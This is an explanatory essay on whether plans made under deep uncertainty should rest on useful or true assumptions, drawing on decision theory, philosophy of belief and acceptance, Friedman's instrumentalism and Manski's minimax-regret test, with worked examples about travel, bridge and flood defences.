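# Should plans made under deep uncertainty rest on useful assumptions or true ones?

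## What does it mean to plan on an assumption you do not believe?

A planning assumption is a statement about the world that a plan treats as true, whether or not the planner believes it. For example, a traveller with a flight to catch may think the road to the airport is probably clear and still leave an hour early, as if there were going to be a jam. "The road is probably clear" is the traveller's forecast, a statement of what they expect to happen and how likely it is. "There will be a jam" is the planning assumption. Although the two conflict, the traveller isn't confused, because they use the assumption to decide when to leave, not to predict the traffic.

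Governments also plan on assumptions they do not expect to come true. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5 to 25 percent over five years, so such a pandemic probably will not happen in that time. The government still asks firms to check that they could cope with prolonged staff absences, based on a scenario in which half the population falls ill. It calls this a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of a risk after planners have excluded the highly unlikely extremes. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses the same method for threats to health. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) warns that its scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". UKHSA analysts write each scenario first, then score its likelihood and its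 harm separately from 1 to 5.

In both cases the planners have at least a rough forecast to compare with the assumption. Planning is harder when they have no forecast they trust, as often happens with sea defences for the end of the century or preparations for advanced AI. They still have to assume something. One proposal is to adopt whichever assumption leads to the best decisions, whether or not it is true. The obvious worry is that planners who stop asking whether an assumption is true will drift towards the ones they like. The proposal is easier to understand after looking at the standard way of choosing when the odds are known.

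### Choosing when the odds are known

A credence is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers often tie it to betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. That person should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed, so their credence that it is open is 0.75.

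Credences alone do not say what to do, because the stakes matter too. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes the table from which decision theorists usually begin. It has a row for each action, a column for each state (each way the relevant part of the world might turn out) and, in each cell, the consequence of taking that action in that state. The expected value of an action is the average of the values along its row, weighted by the planner's credence in each state:

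EV(a) = Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is the action, *s* is a state, p(s) is the credence in that state, and u(a, s) is how good or bad the result is. Suppose the traveller has a credence of 0.9 in a clear road and 0.1 in a jam. Leaving early costs 20 units of lost sleep whatever happens, and missing the flight costs 300. Then:

EV(leave early) = 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−20) = −20

EV(leave late) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−300) = −30

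Leaving early is better, although the road is probably clear. With these stakes, that holds whenever the traveller thinks the chance of a jam is above 1 in 15. The traveller reached this answer without assuming a jam. Assuming there will be a jam happens to give the same departure time, and it is quicker.

Helgeson illustrates such a table with roulette, which is an ideal case for this method. The acts are the bets and the states are the slots where the ball can land. A gambler at a fair wheel with 37 slots is uncertain only about where the ball will stop. The gambler knows how the wheel works, that each slot has a 1 in 37 chance, and what every bet pays.

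### Deep uncertainty

Many planners are not in the gambler's position. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organisation, gives a definition in three parts. Deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right conceptual models, meaning the account of how the main forces in a system affect one another;
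- the probabilities to put on the key variables;
- how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

A city deciding how high to build a sea wall could easily face all of these disagreements. Its scientists may disagree about how ice sheets respond to warming, which is a dispute about the model. Scientists who share a model may still give different odds of a two-metre rise in sea level. Residents may disagree about how much a beach is worth compared with the houses behind it, which oceanography can't settle.

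The expected-value formula still makes sense in such a case, but the planner lacks the numbers to put into it, and more careful arithmetic will not supply them. The traveller would face a small version of this problem if one traffic service put the chance of a jam at 2 percent, another put it at 20 percent, and the traveller had no idea which to trust. Leaving late would have an expected value of −6 on the first estimate, so the traveller should stay in bed, but −60 on the second, so the traveller should get up.

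Helgeson points out that decision theorists have developed rules for people who lack a full set of probabilities. Some rules compare actions by their worst outcomes, and others use a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. But these rules still require someone to have listed the actions worth considering and every contingency that matters, and under deep uncertainty people may disagree about those lists too.

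RAND's researchers object to what they call "predict-then-act", settling on a forecast and then choosing the best action for it. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed asking which actions today would be consistent with long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. They look for strategies that do acceptably well across many futures. Adopting a single useful assumption is a different response to the same uncertainty, and it requires an explanation of how a person can reason from a statement without believing it.

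### Belief and acceptance

Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, which means deciding to treat a statement as true in one context of reasoning, whether or not one believes it. People have much more control over what they accept than over what they believe. For example, the traveller can decide to set the alarm as if there will be a traffic jam, even without being able to simply decide to believe in one.

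A person can also believe something without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone about to climb a ladder who sincerely believes it is stable but, because so much depends on being right, does not accept that it is until after shaking it. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) distinguished acceptance from belief by its dependence on context. It can be reasonable to take something for granted for one purpose and not for another. In one of Bratman's examples, a builder working out whether there is money for the whole job assumes that every subcontractor's cost will be at the top of the estimated range. If asked to bet on the final bill, the same builder would name a lower figure.

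Paglieri argues in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* that this attitude does not deserve its own name, because ordinary beliefs and goals explain the builder's behaviour. The builder believes that very high costs are possible, though unlikely, and badly wants to avoid financial trouble. On this view, "accepting" the top figure is a loose way of describing caution. The traveller's sum gives the view some support, since it produced the early start from credences and stakes alone. It is less clear how the view helps a planner who has no credences. A belief that something bad is *possible* is a reason to take some precaution, but it does not determine how much. Assuming the top of the range does, though the amount may be wrong.

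A planner can accept a single statement, such as "half the population falls ill", or a whole model, which is a simplified description of how some part of the world works. Planning on a model means accepting that description for the purpose of the plan, including the parts everybody knows are false.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that you may plan on something you don't believe can mean at least three things. The first is that a simplified model can be close enough to the truth to use. The second is that, when several models have not been ruled out, the planner may pick the one whose use has the best consequences. The third, which is the most disputed, is that a planner may adopt an assumption they think improbable because the plan can succeed only if it holds. Each needs its own argument, since an argument for one may not support the others.

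The first case is a simplified model. Suppose the airport is 60 kilometres away and a traveller calculates the journey time at a steady 60 kilometres an hour. No car travels at a steady speed, because it stops at lights and speeds up on open stretches. But if the real journey takes between 55 and 65 minutes and the traveller has allowed 75, the error makes no difference, because it is smaller than the margin in the plan. Anyone can check this by timing the journey. The traveller also still believes something true that matters to the decision, namely that the model gets the journey time roughly right. Perhaps that is why simplification causes so little philosophical trouble. Paglieri notes that Bratman admitted such cases give no conclusive reason to separate acceptance from belief.

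The claim about choosing among live models goes further, because the planner does not know that the chosen model is even roughly right. In the example of the two traffic services, if the traveller acts on the 2 percent figure and the true chance is 20 percent, leaving late has an expected value of −60 when −20 was available, a loss of 40. If the traveller acts on the 20 percent figure and the true chance is 2 percent, the loss is only 14. So there is a case for planning on the 20 percent figure even if the traveller cannot show that it is more accurate.

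However, it does depend on taking that service seriously. With these numbers, a traveller who gave it less than about a 26 percent chance of being the right one would do better, on average, to act on the other. Much therefore depends on which models count as "still in play", and deciding that looks very much like judging what is true. The British officials make such a judgement when they exclude highly unlikely extremes from their worst cases. A defender of choosing by consequences can reply that roughly sorting models into plausible and implausible is far less demanding for experts than agreeing on a probability, and that experts who will never agree on the probability may still manage the sorting.

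The best-known examples of adopting an improbable assumption come from bridge. One player, the declarer, undertakes to win a certain number of tricks (the contract) without seeing the opponents' cards. Robson (1996), in *Wishful thinking*, describes a declarer who must work out which opponent holds the queen of trumps. East's opening bid promised a fairly strong hand of 12 to 14 high-card points, so East is the natural guess. But the contract will fail unless East also holds a certain missing ace, so the declarer assumes that East has it. With the high cards East has already shown, the ace would bring East to 13 points, and the queen would take the total above 14. On that assumption, West must hold the queen, and the declarer plays accordingly.

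Assuming that East has the ace reverses the declarer's decision about the queen. If the assumption is right, the contract succeeds. If it is wrong, the contract was going to fail anyway, and the declarer may fail by two tricks instead of one, which Robson considers a small loss. The reasoning holds even if East is unlikely to have the ace, because the contract is hopeless if East doesn't have it.

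Stewart (2015), in *Bridge by Frank Stewart*, calls this "thoughtful wishing" and gives a rule for distinguishing it from wishful thinking. If the contract can succeed only if the cards lie a certain way, the declarer should assume that they do. If only a certain layout endangers the contract, the declarer should assume that layout and take precautions. In Stewart's example, the declarer hoped that East held the king of diamonds, but West held it and the contract failed by one trick. The hopeful assumption was unnecessary because another way of playing the suit would have been safe wherever the king was.

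In a passage Paglieri quotes, Bratman describes a soldier who writes a letter in the morning expressing doubts about surviving the day, and then takes survival for granted when planning the day's tour of the battlefield. The soldier could hardly plan the day otherwise.

Military planners are wary of this kind of reasoning. Hammons (2018), in *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a guide for American staff officers, quotes the official requirement that an assumption be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue". The soldier's assumption is essential, but it must also be realistic, and it is less clear that an assumption the planner thinks improbable can be. Hammons adds that assumptions should never make a problem easier, and passes on a warning from senior officials, "Don't wish away the problem". The guide's example of a bad assumption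 is "We will establish sea control no later than D+9", that is, by the ninth day after the operation begins. A campaign may be impossible without control of the sea, but the navy has to win that control, and a plan that assumes it leaves out part of the work.

The declarer's assumption was about cards that the opponents already held, which the declarer could not change, whereas the faulty military assumption is about the result of the planners' own efforts. If the assumption is wrong, the declarer loses one more trick in a contract that had already failed, but a commander who has not won control of the sea by the tenth day still has troops to supply. Hammons therefore wants planners to consider how each assumption might fail and to use that to decide which alternative plans to prepare.

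## Why judge a planning model by its usefulness instead of its truth?

Instrumentalism is the view that a theory is a tool for making predictions, and that people should judge it only by how well it does that job. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman’s “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, compares theories on this view to scissors. It makes no sense to ask whether scissors are true, only whether they cut. A planner can take the same attitude to a planning model, except that the model's job is to lead to good decisions. There are four main arguments for doing so:

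- Every model is false in some respect. A test that every model fails cannot help anyone choose between models. So planners need a different test.
- Making a model more accurate costs time and money. Past some point, the extra accuracy does not improve the decision enough to pay for itself. So planners should sometimes stop at a model they know to be inaccurate.
- Some errors cost more than others. A model that is often wrong in a cheap way can do less damage than one that is occasionally wrong in an expensive way. So the more accurate model is not always the better one to plan on.
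- People who act together need their plans to fit. The plans may not fit if each person works from a private best guess. So a group may need a shared assumption that some of its members do not believe.

The argument about costly errors makes the strongest case for a less accurate model when nobody knows how large the more accurate model's errors are. Suppose a town is building a flood wall and has two models of how high the water will reach. The more accurate model is 10 centimetres too low half the time and 10 centimetres too high the other half. The less accurate model is always 30 centimetres too high. Every 10 centimetres of unnecessary wall costs £1 million, and a wall that is too low leads to £50 million of flood damage. If the town builds to the height a model gives, the expected cost is £25.5 million with the more accurate model and £3 million with the less accurate one, so the less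 accurate model is more useful. But if the town knows how large the more accurate model's errors can be, it will add 10 centimetres to that model's answer, which reduces the expected cost to £1 million.

The argument about acting together is simpler. Two crews digging a tunnel from opposite ends should use the same survey. If it places the whole mountain a metre too far east, they will still meet, whereas two better surveys that disagree by half a metre could leave a step in the middle. Bratman bases a general account of planning on people's limited time and attention and their need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. But the need to coordinate only gives each crew a reason to use the same survey as the other, not a reason to prefer a false survey to a true one.

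### Friedman's falling ball

The best-known case for judging theories by their usefulness is *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a 1953 essay by the American economist Milton Friedman. Economists commonly assumed that firms maximise profits, and critics objected that real managers do not make the necessary calculations. Friedman replied that economists should test a theory by comparing its predictions with experience, and that unrealistic assumptions do not count against a theory that predicts well.

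Friedman's main example is the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², where *s* is the distance fallen, *t* is the time and *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. According to the formula, a ball dropped from a 64-foot roof lands after two seconds. The formula is exact only in a vacuum, where air pressure is zero, and air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thought it foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero without saying what is being dropped and from where. It is close enough for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather. The formula also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there and the assumption of a vacuum is nearer the truth.

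The argument can be set out like this:

1. The purpose of a theory is to predict things that people have not yet observed.
2. Nobody can tell how badly a false assumption will damage a prediction just by measuring how false it is.
3. People can find out by comparing the theory's predictions with what happens.
4. So people should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions.

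Friedman applied this to firms by comparing them to an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the geometry and does very fast calculations, although no player does. Similarly, firms may behave *as if* they were maximising profits, because firms that did anything very different would tend to go out of business. Friedman also recognised that extra accuracy may not be worth the effort. For example, a more general theory of falling bodies allows for air resistance but takes more work to use.

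Friedman's test needs a record of predictions, which planners usually lack under deep uncertainty. We trust the billiard hypothesis because experts keep making their shots, but a council planning sea defences for the end of the century cannot wait to see which model was right. Friedman accepted that people sometimes have to judge a theory before they can test it satisfactorily, and that they must then rely on inadequate evidence. He allowed that assumptions could supply some of that evidence, for example when the same assumption has worked well in related theories. So even Friedman's essay gives planners a reason to look at a model's assumptions when they have no record of its predictions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks they have a reason to look whenever they apply a model to a new case.

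A planner also needs a model that leads to good decisions, which accurate prediction doesn't guarantee. A town that simply built to the figure from the flood model with the larger prediction errors still faced a lower expected cost, because it avoided the flood damage. The economist Charles Manski has proposed a formal test that scores models by the decisions they lead to.

### What Friedman meant by an assumption

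Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, objects that Friedman used the word "assumption" for several different things. One confusion is between leaving something out and getting something wrong. Friedman pointed out that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would, absurdly, have to include the colour of the traders' eyes. But omitting eye colour does not make a theory false. Every theory is incomplete, but that does not excuse false assumptions about how traders behave.

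This weakens the first of the four arguments. "Every model is false" often means only that every model leaves things out. A planner can accept that and still prefer models whose positive claims are true.

Mäki also argues that the vacuum and the profit-maximising firm are a bad match. The vacuum assumption removes a cause, air pressure, so that the physicist can study gravity alone. The assumption about firms does the opposite, because it names the cause that is supposed to be at work. A proper comparison would look like this:

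| What the assumption does | Falling ball | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Names the main cause | The Earth's gravity pulls on the ball | Firms seek the highest expected returns |
| Removes other causes | Air pressure is zero | No other motive has any strength |

Gravity may still pull on the ball just as the theory says, even if air pressure isn't zero. But if firms don't seek profits at all, the economist is wrong about the main cause. That error is more serious, and the success of the vacuum assumption doesn't justify it.

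The best reply, which Mäki develops from work by the philosopher Alan Musgrave, is to restate each false assumption as the true claim its user has in mind. "There is no air" is false, but it can be restated as "air resistance makes too little difference to matter for this ball and this purpose", which can be true. The traveller's steady 60 kilometres an hour becomes "lights and traffic will not add more than a quarter of an hour". Some assumptions, once restated, are about the model instead of the world, such as "this makes the equations solvable", and these give a planner no reason to think the model's answer is right.

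It is less clear whether this was Friedman's own view, and Mäki admits to partly rewriting his essay. Friedman writes that the relevant question is whether assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", which fits, but also that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Mäki notes that, taken literally, the second remark would make it even better to assume that air pressure is infinite. Hoyningen-Huene thinks readers have misunderstood such remarks. Friedman put "assumptions" in quotation marks in 37 of the 73 places where it appears, and Hoyningen-Huene connects this unusual meaning with the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", deliberately simplified pictures of social life.

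The restatement makes the instrumentalist case more believable and less radical. A planner may use a false model, but only with good reason to think it's true that the model's errors won't lead to a bad decision.

### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a similar distinction between using a theory and believing it, in the philosophy of physics. Physical theories describe things that nobody can observe unaided, such as electrons. Van Fraassen argued that science can succeed without getting these right, as long as its theories are empirically adequate, meaning that their claims about observable things are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his 1980 definition, in which accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". His argument is roughly that science aims only at empirical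 adequacy and that accepting a theory means judging that it meets this aim, so a scientist can accept a theory without believing its claims about electrons.

*Constructive Empiricism and Anti-Realism* objects that the distinction between believing a theory and merely accepting it may make no practical difference. Two scientists who differ only in this way will run the same experiments and react in the same way to new results, so an observer might be unable to tell them apart unless they discussed philosophy.

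Planners may be better able to answer this objection than physicists, because they usually accept an assumption only for some purposes. Bratman's builder budgets for the highest costs but would bet on a lower bill, so offering a bet would reveal the difference between what the builder accepts and what the builder believes. The objection would apply to an organisation that used one scenario for everything from budgets to press statements. Its staff might privately disbelieve the scenario, but it would be hard to see what effect their disbelief had.

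Van Fraassen's view also permits less than planners need. It lets a scientist remain undecided about a theory's claims about unobservable things if the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it is right about everything observable. But competing models disagree about the height of the sea in 2100, which will be observable. A council that plans with one of these models usually does not believe that the model is empirically adequate.

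In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that people should assess a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. This standard suits planners better than truth does. People use models for particular jobs, and a model can be accurate in ways that don't matter to a job while being wrong in ways that do, so an overall score for accuracy can mislead. Friedman illustrated the same idea with a chalk mark, which counts as a line when it stands for a demand curve and as a surface when it colours in a country on a map. A chalk manufacturer has to treat it as a solid, because drawing it uses up chalk.

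Climate scientists already judge models by their usefulness for a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they evaluated CMIP6, a large international collection of climate models. They gave some models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but kept them when estimating certain other variables. Asking whether those models were good or bad in general would have made little sense.

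Judging a model by its purpose also lets planners consider the consequences of different errors. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that scientific assessment must include goals traditionally kept separate from the pursuit of knowledge. For example, a town may want an answer before the flood season and prefer overestimating the water level to underestimating it. These goals affect which model is adequate, though not how high the water will be.

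Judging models by their usefulness has two practical difficulties. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbe research to show that judging by purpose can fail when the people who produce data are separate from those who use it. Planning often has the same split. A national agency may publish one set of flood figures for engineers, insurers and house buyers, and it can't check that the figures suit every use. The second difficulty is telling whether a model is adequate at all. In a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation* (2024), Parker lists the obstacles, which include having few observations of the thing the model describes, a problem that is worst in the cases where planners would most like to stop arguing about truth.

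### Can usefulness justify belief?

So far the planner has needed only to accept a useful model. There is a much older dispute about whether the planner could also have a reason to believe it.

Besides context and control, Bratman named two more differences between belief and acceptance. Belief aims at truth, but practical considerations can shape what a person accepts. A person's beliefs also ought to fit together into one consistent view, while the things they accept for different purposes need not. *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)* (Gao, 2016) adapts one of Bratman's examples. A visitor to Rome in June has no forecast and no settled belief about the weather. The visitor takes it for granted that it will stay dry, because that makes the day easier to plan, and leaves the umbrella at the hotel. The same visitor would not rely on dry weather when deciding what odds to take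 in a bet.

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes belief from acceptance mainly by how much control we have over each. He treats belief as a passive feeling and acceptance as an active policy, and asks which of them a jury's verdict should express. A juror might feel sure of a defendant's guilt because of a newspaper story that the court has ruled out as evidence. The juror can't choose to stop feeling sure, but can decide to reason only from the evidence heard in court. Similarly, a defence lawyer can accept for professional purposes that a client is innocent without believing it.

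If belief is involuntary, a benefit can't produce it directly. Someone might say that the Moon is hollow in return for £1,000, but the money would not convince them. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford thought that letting convenience shape belief was also morally wrong. His 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner who doubts the safety of an old ship about to carry emigrants across the sea, but repairs would be expensive. The owner dwells on the voyages the ship has survived, comes to believe sincerely that it is safe, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held that the owner was guilty of the passengers' deaths, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

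Clifford's shipowner would have been worse if he had privately thought the ship unsafe but accepted, for planning purposes, that it was sound. Acting on an accepted assumption can drown people just as easily as acting on a belief, so replacing belief with acceptance answers the point about control but not all of Clifford's moral complaint.

The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that we want to believe truths as well as avoid errors, and that someone who believes only with sufficient evidence will miss some truths. When a choice is important and unavoidable, and the evidence cannot settle it, James thought a person may believe what they hope is true. He was especially interested in cases where a belief helps to make itself true. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, he imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap.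 If the climber is confident, he jumps well, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates, gets tired, jumps in despair and falls.

Suppose the confident climber succeeds seven times in ten and the doubting one four times in ten. Becoming confident raises the climber's chance of success and so justifies a forecast of 70 percent, but it doesn't justify certainty. If waiting for rescue would work nine times in ten, the climber should wait, yet someone certain of making the jump may not compare the two. It seems safer to choose between jumping and waiting on an honest forecast, and to work up the confidence afterwards.

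The example also depends on confidence improving the climber's own physical performance. A town's confidence about its river does not lower the water. Confidence may well help planners who need to persuade people or keep a team going, but each plan needs an account of how the belief would improve the result.

Some philosophers today go further than James. Susanna Rinard argues in *No Exception for Belief* (2017) that we should decide what to believe the same way we decide what to do, by asking what would be best. On this view, if believing in recovery makes a patient more likely to recover, the patient has a real reason to believe it, even if the odds are against it.

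In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter proposes that the attitude at stake in such cases is acceptance. Soter starts from the standard picture that beliefs form spontaneously in response to evidence. If we cannot choose to believe something for practical reasons, it is hard to see how we could have a duty to believe it. But we can stop a belief from having its usual effects, which Soter compares to regulating an emotion. An angry person can keep the anger from steering what they say while still feeling it, and a person who accepts something can similarly keep a contrary belief from steering their reasoning.

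This works well for the lawyer, who needs only to reason and speak as if the client were innocent. It is less clear that it works for the climber or the patient, whose benefit may depend on really being confident. A planner's position is much more like the lawyer's. A budget or a flood wall is the same whether or not anybody believes the assumption behind it, so the case for planning on useful assumptions doesn't depend on Rinard being right.

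### Accepting a probability in order to act

Planners can accept probabilities as well as plain statements. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow is no more definite than "somewhere between 10 and 80 percent". If you'll be wearing a $3,000 suede coat, that range is enough to decide, because taking an umbrella is the best choice at every probability in it. In other cases, the best choice depends on which probability you use, so you have to pick one before you can use the expected-value formula to decide.

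Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, proposes that you can accept a precise probability for the purpose of the decision while your credence stays vague. The proposal builds on work by Sarah Moss and responds to a puzzle from Adam Elga about two bets, offered one after the other:

- Bet A pays $15 if tomorrow is dry and loses $10 if it rains.
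- Bet B pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if tomorrow is dry.

Anyone who takes both bets wins $5 whatever happens, so turning both down looks foolish. Yet someone with the vague credence could justify refusing both by using a different probability for each. At an 80 percent chance of rain, bet A has an expected value of −$5. At a 10 percent chance, bet B has an expected value of −$7.50. The mistake is switching probabilities between the bets. No single probability justifies refusing both, because A is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is below 60 percent and B whenever it is above 40 percent.

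Lennertz gives three limits on accepting whichever number is convenient. First, people can't bring themselves to accept some things, such as a 2 percent chance of falling if they jump off a bridge. Second, it is irrational to keep switching numbers within a single piece of reasoning. Third, it is usually irrational to accept a number outside the range of your credence, so a person whose credence in rain ranges from 10 to 80 percent usually should not plan on a 1 percent chance of it.

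The word "usually" allows for exceptions. A hiker whose weather models give a chance of rain between 51.073 and 54.924 percent may as well call it 50. Another exception is someone who knows that the evidence makes it either 1 percent or 99 percent likely that their team won last night, but can't work out which. A correct guess pays $100, and a friend who knows the result will tell them over the phone for $20. If they accept either 1 or 99 percent, guessing has an expected value of $99 and phoning is worth only $80. If they accept 50 percent, guessing has an expected value of $50, so phoning is better. Accepting 50 percent therefore leads to the sensible choice, although they are sure the evidence doesn't support it.

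I am less comfortable with the third exception. Suppose you think the chance that your keys are in your office is between 1 and 5 percent, but your partner won't help you look unless you accept that it is 25 percent. Lennertz thinks it can be rational to agree, because you need the help. That seems fine for lost keys, but a planner could use the same reasoning to accept whatever estimate of flood risk a developer demanded in return for cooperating.

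Even if the limits have no exceptions, they leave plenty of room to choose a convenient assumption. The traveller with two traffic services has a range of 2 to 20 percent for the chance of a jam, and should get up early if the chance is above about 6.7 percent. A traveller who wants to stay in bed can accept 5 percent and stick to it without breaking the limits. Lennertz acknowledges a similar freedom in the case of the football result, and calls guessing immediately more risky or foolhardy than irrational. To rule out 5 percent, the traveller needs another reason, such as that wrongly planning on the low figure is worse than wrongly planning on the high one.

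Lennertz also leaves a loophole by allowing people to accept different numbers in different contexts. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they put the chance of blue below one third. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests that they put it above one third. Lennertz defends them by arguing that both choices follow from one steady preference for known odds.

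A similar check would catch some convenient numbers in planning. A city might use a high estimate of rainfall to size its drains and a low one to size its reservoirs. The estimates conflict, but both follow from a policy of caution that the city could have announced before knowing what either project would cost. A city that did the reverse would also be consistent, but its policy would be to spend as little as possible.

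## When does a false model lead to a good decision?

Lennertz's limits allow the sleepy traveller to plan on a 5 percent chance of a jam. Whether 5 percent is a good figure depends on what will happen if it is wrong, which is the question behind Charles Manski's test for models. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, built the test on Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, a general account of how to use data to choose actions. Wald does not seem to have discussed models explicitly, but Manski showed that the theory can handle them, including models that everyone knows are false.

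### From a list of possibilities to regret

Suppose a coastal town can build low, medium or high flood defences, and the sea may rise by a small, moderate or large amount. The town's total losses, counting both the cost of building and any flood damage, would be as follows (in £ million):

| | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low defences | 10 | 70 | 210 |
| Medium defences | 30 | 30 | 130 |
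| High defences | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Manski's test works like this:

1. The planner lists every state they consider possible. This list is the state space, and here it has three entries.
2. The planner chooses a model. The states that the model allows make up the model space, which is usually smaller or simpler than the state space. If the town assumes a moderate rise, its model space contains only that. A model space can also lie entirely outside the state space, as when a physicist assumes a vacuum that nobody thinks is there.
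3. The planner finds the action that would be best if the model were exactly right. Manski calls this as-if optimisation. A town that assumes a moderate rise builds medium defences, because they lose 30 in that state and the alternatives lose 60 and 70.
4. The planner works out the regret of that action in every state in the state space. Regret is the loss from an action compared with the best action for the state that turns out to be real. In a large rise, medium defences lose 130 and high ones would have lost 60, so the regret is 70.
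5. The planner takes the largest of these figures, which is the action's maximum regret.

Repeating the calculation for all three kinds of defence gives these regrets:

| | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low defences | 0 | 40 | 150 | 150 |
| Medium defences | 20 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| High defences | 50 | 30 | 0 | 50 |

Under the minimax-regret rule, the planner chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret, so the town should build high defences. If A is the list of actions, S is the state space, and u(a, s) is how good the result of action *a* is in state *s*, the rule is:

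min(a ∈ A) max(s ∈ S) [ max(b ∈ A) u(b, s) − u(a, s) ]

In each state, the regret of action *a* is the best result that any action *b* could achieve minus the result of *a*. The formula selects the action whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, according to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026). Wald had concentrated on expected value and on maximin, which compares actions only by their worst outcomes. Maximin would also lead the town to build high defences, but the two rules often produce different choices. Manski prefers minimax regret partly because maximin can be absurdly cautious. In a trial comparing two medical treatments, a planner who follows maximin ignores the results. In common trial designs, minimising maximum regret roughly amounts to choosing the treatment that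 did better.

### Judging a plan by more than its own model

Manski's central point is that planners must judge a decision over the whole state space and not just over the model space. The town shows why. Low defences have no regret if the rise is small, medium defences have none if it is moderate, and high defences have none if it is large. So if the town checked each plan only against the assumption behind it, all three would get a perfect score. (Some other cautious methods start from one favoured model and penalise distance from it, whereas Manski starts from the full list.)

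Now suppose the town thinks a small rise has a probability of 0.5, a moderate rise 0.4 and a large rise 0.1. The expected loss from low defences is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.1 × 210 = 54. The three possible planning assumptions then compare as follows:

| Planning assumption | Chance that it is true | Defences built | Expected loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rise will be small | 50% | Low | 54 | 150 |
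| The rise will be moderate | 40% | Medium | 40 | 70 |
| The rise will be large | 10% | High | 60 | 50 |

If the town plans as if the most likely outcome were certain, it will build low defences, which are worse than medium ones on both measures. Low defences cost £20 million less than medium ones if the rise is small, but £40 million more if it is moderate and £80 million more if it is large. The town does better to assume a moderate rise, even though that assumption is probably false.

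The town should assume a moderate rise if its rule is to minimize expected loss, and a large one if its rule is to minimize maximum regret. Decision theory does not settle which rule to use. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) say that once a planner has ruled out dominated actions, there are at most "reasonable" ways to choose among the rest. An action is dominated if another does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. None of the town's three options is dominated.

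The useful assumption can also depend on which actions are available. Suppose a developer offers to buy the seafront for housing. The town would gain £30 million if the rise is small, but lose £200 million if it is moderate and £500 million if it is large. Selling has a maximum regret of £440 million, so a town that wants to minimise maximum regret will refuse. But the offer improves the best result available if the rise is small, which increases the maximum regret of high defences from £50 million to £90 million. The maximum regret of medium defences stays at £70 million, so the town should now build those instead. The useful assumption has changed from a large rise to a moderate one, even though the town refuses the offer.

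The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this kind of reversal a very serious fault in the minimax-regret rule. Manski replies that the reversal matters only if it makes people worse off, and that when the rule gives a single answer, that answer is not a dominated action. Medium defences are therefore still a defensible choice, but it is no easier to explain to residents why the developer's offer should have lowered their sea wall.

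### How much a false assumption can cost

Manski has calculated how much worse a false assumption can make predictions in a common situation, where many people don't answer a survey. Suppose a town surveys 100 people, of whom about half will reply, to predict how many residents would leave their homes in a flood. Researchers often assume that answers are "missing at random", which here means that the people who did not reply would have answered like those who did. As-if optimisation then means predicting the average of the replies, so if 60 percent of the replies are yes, the prediction is 60 percent. Assuming instead that exactly half of the people who did not reply would have said yes gives a prediction of 55 percent.

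Manski measured regret in this problem by the average squared error of the prediction. If the people who reply may differ in any way from those who don't, the maximum regret is 0.2404 for the missing-at-random assumption and 0.0620 for the half-and-half assumption. The square roots of these figures give errors of about 49 and 25 percentage points. The missing-at-random assumption does worst when everyone who replies says yes and everyone else would have said no, because the planner predicts 100 percent and the truth is 50. Increasing the sample from 25 people to 100 hardly helps, because it also adds more people who don't reply.

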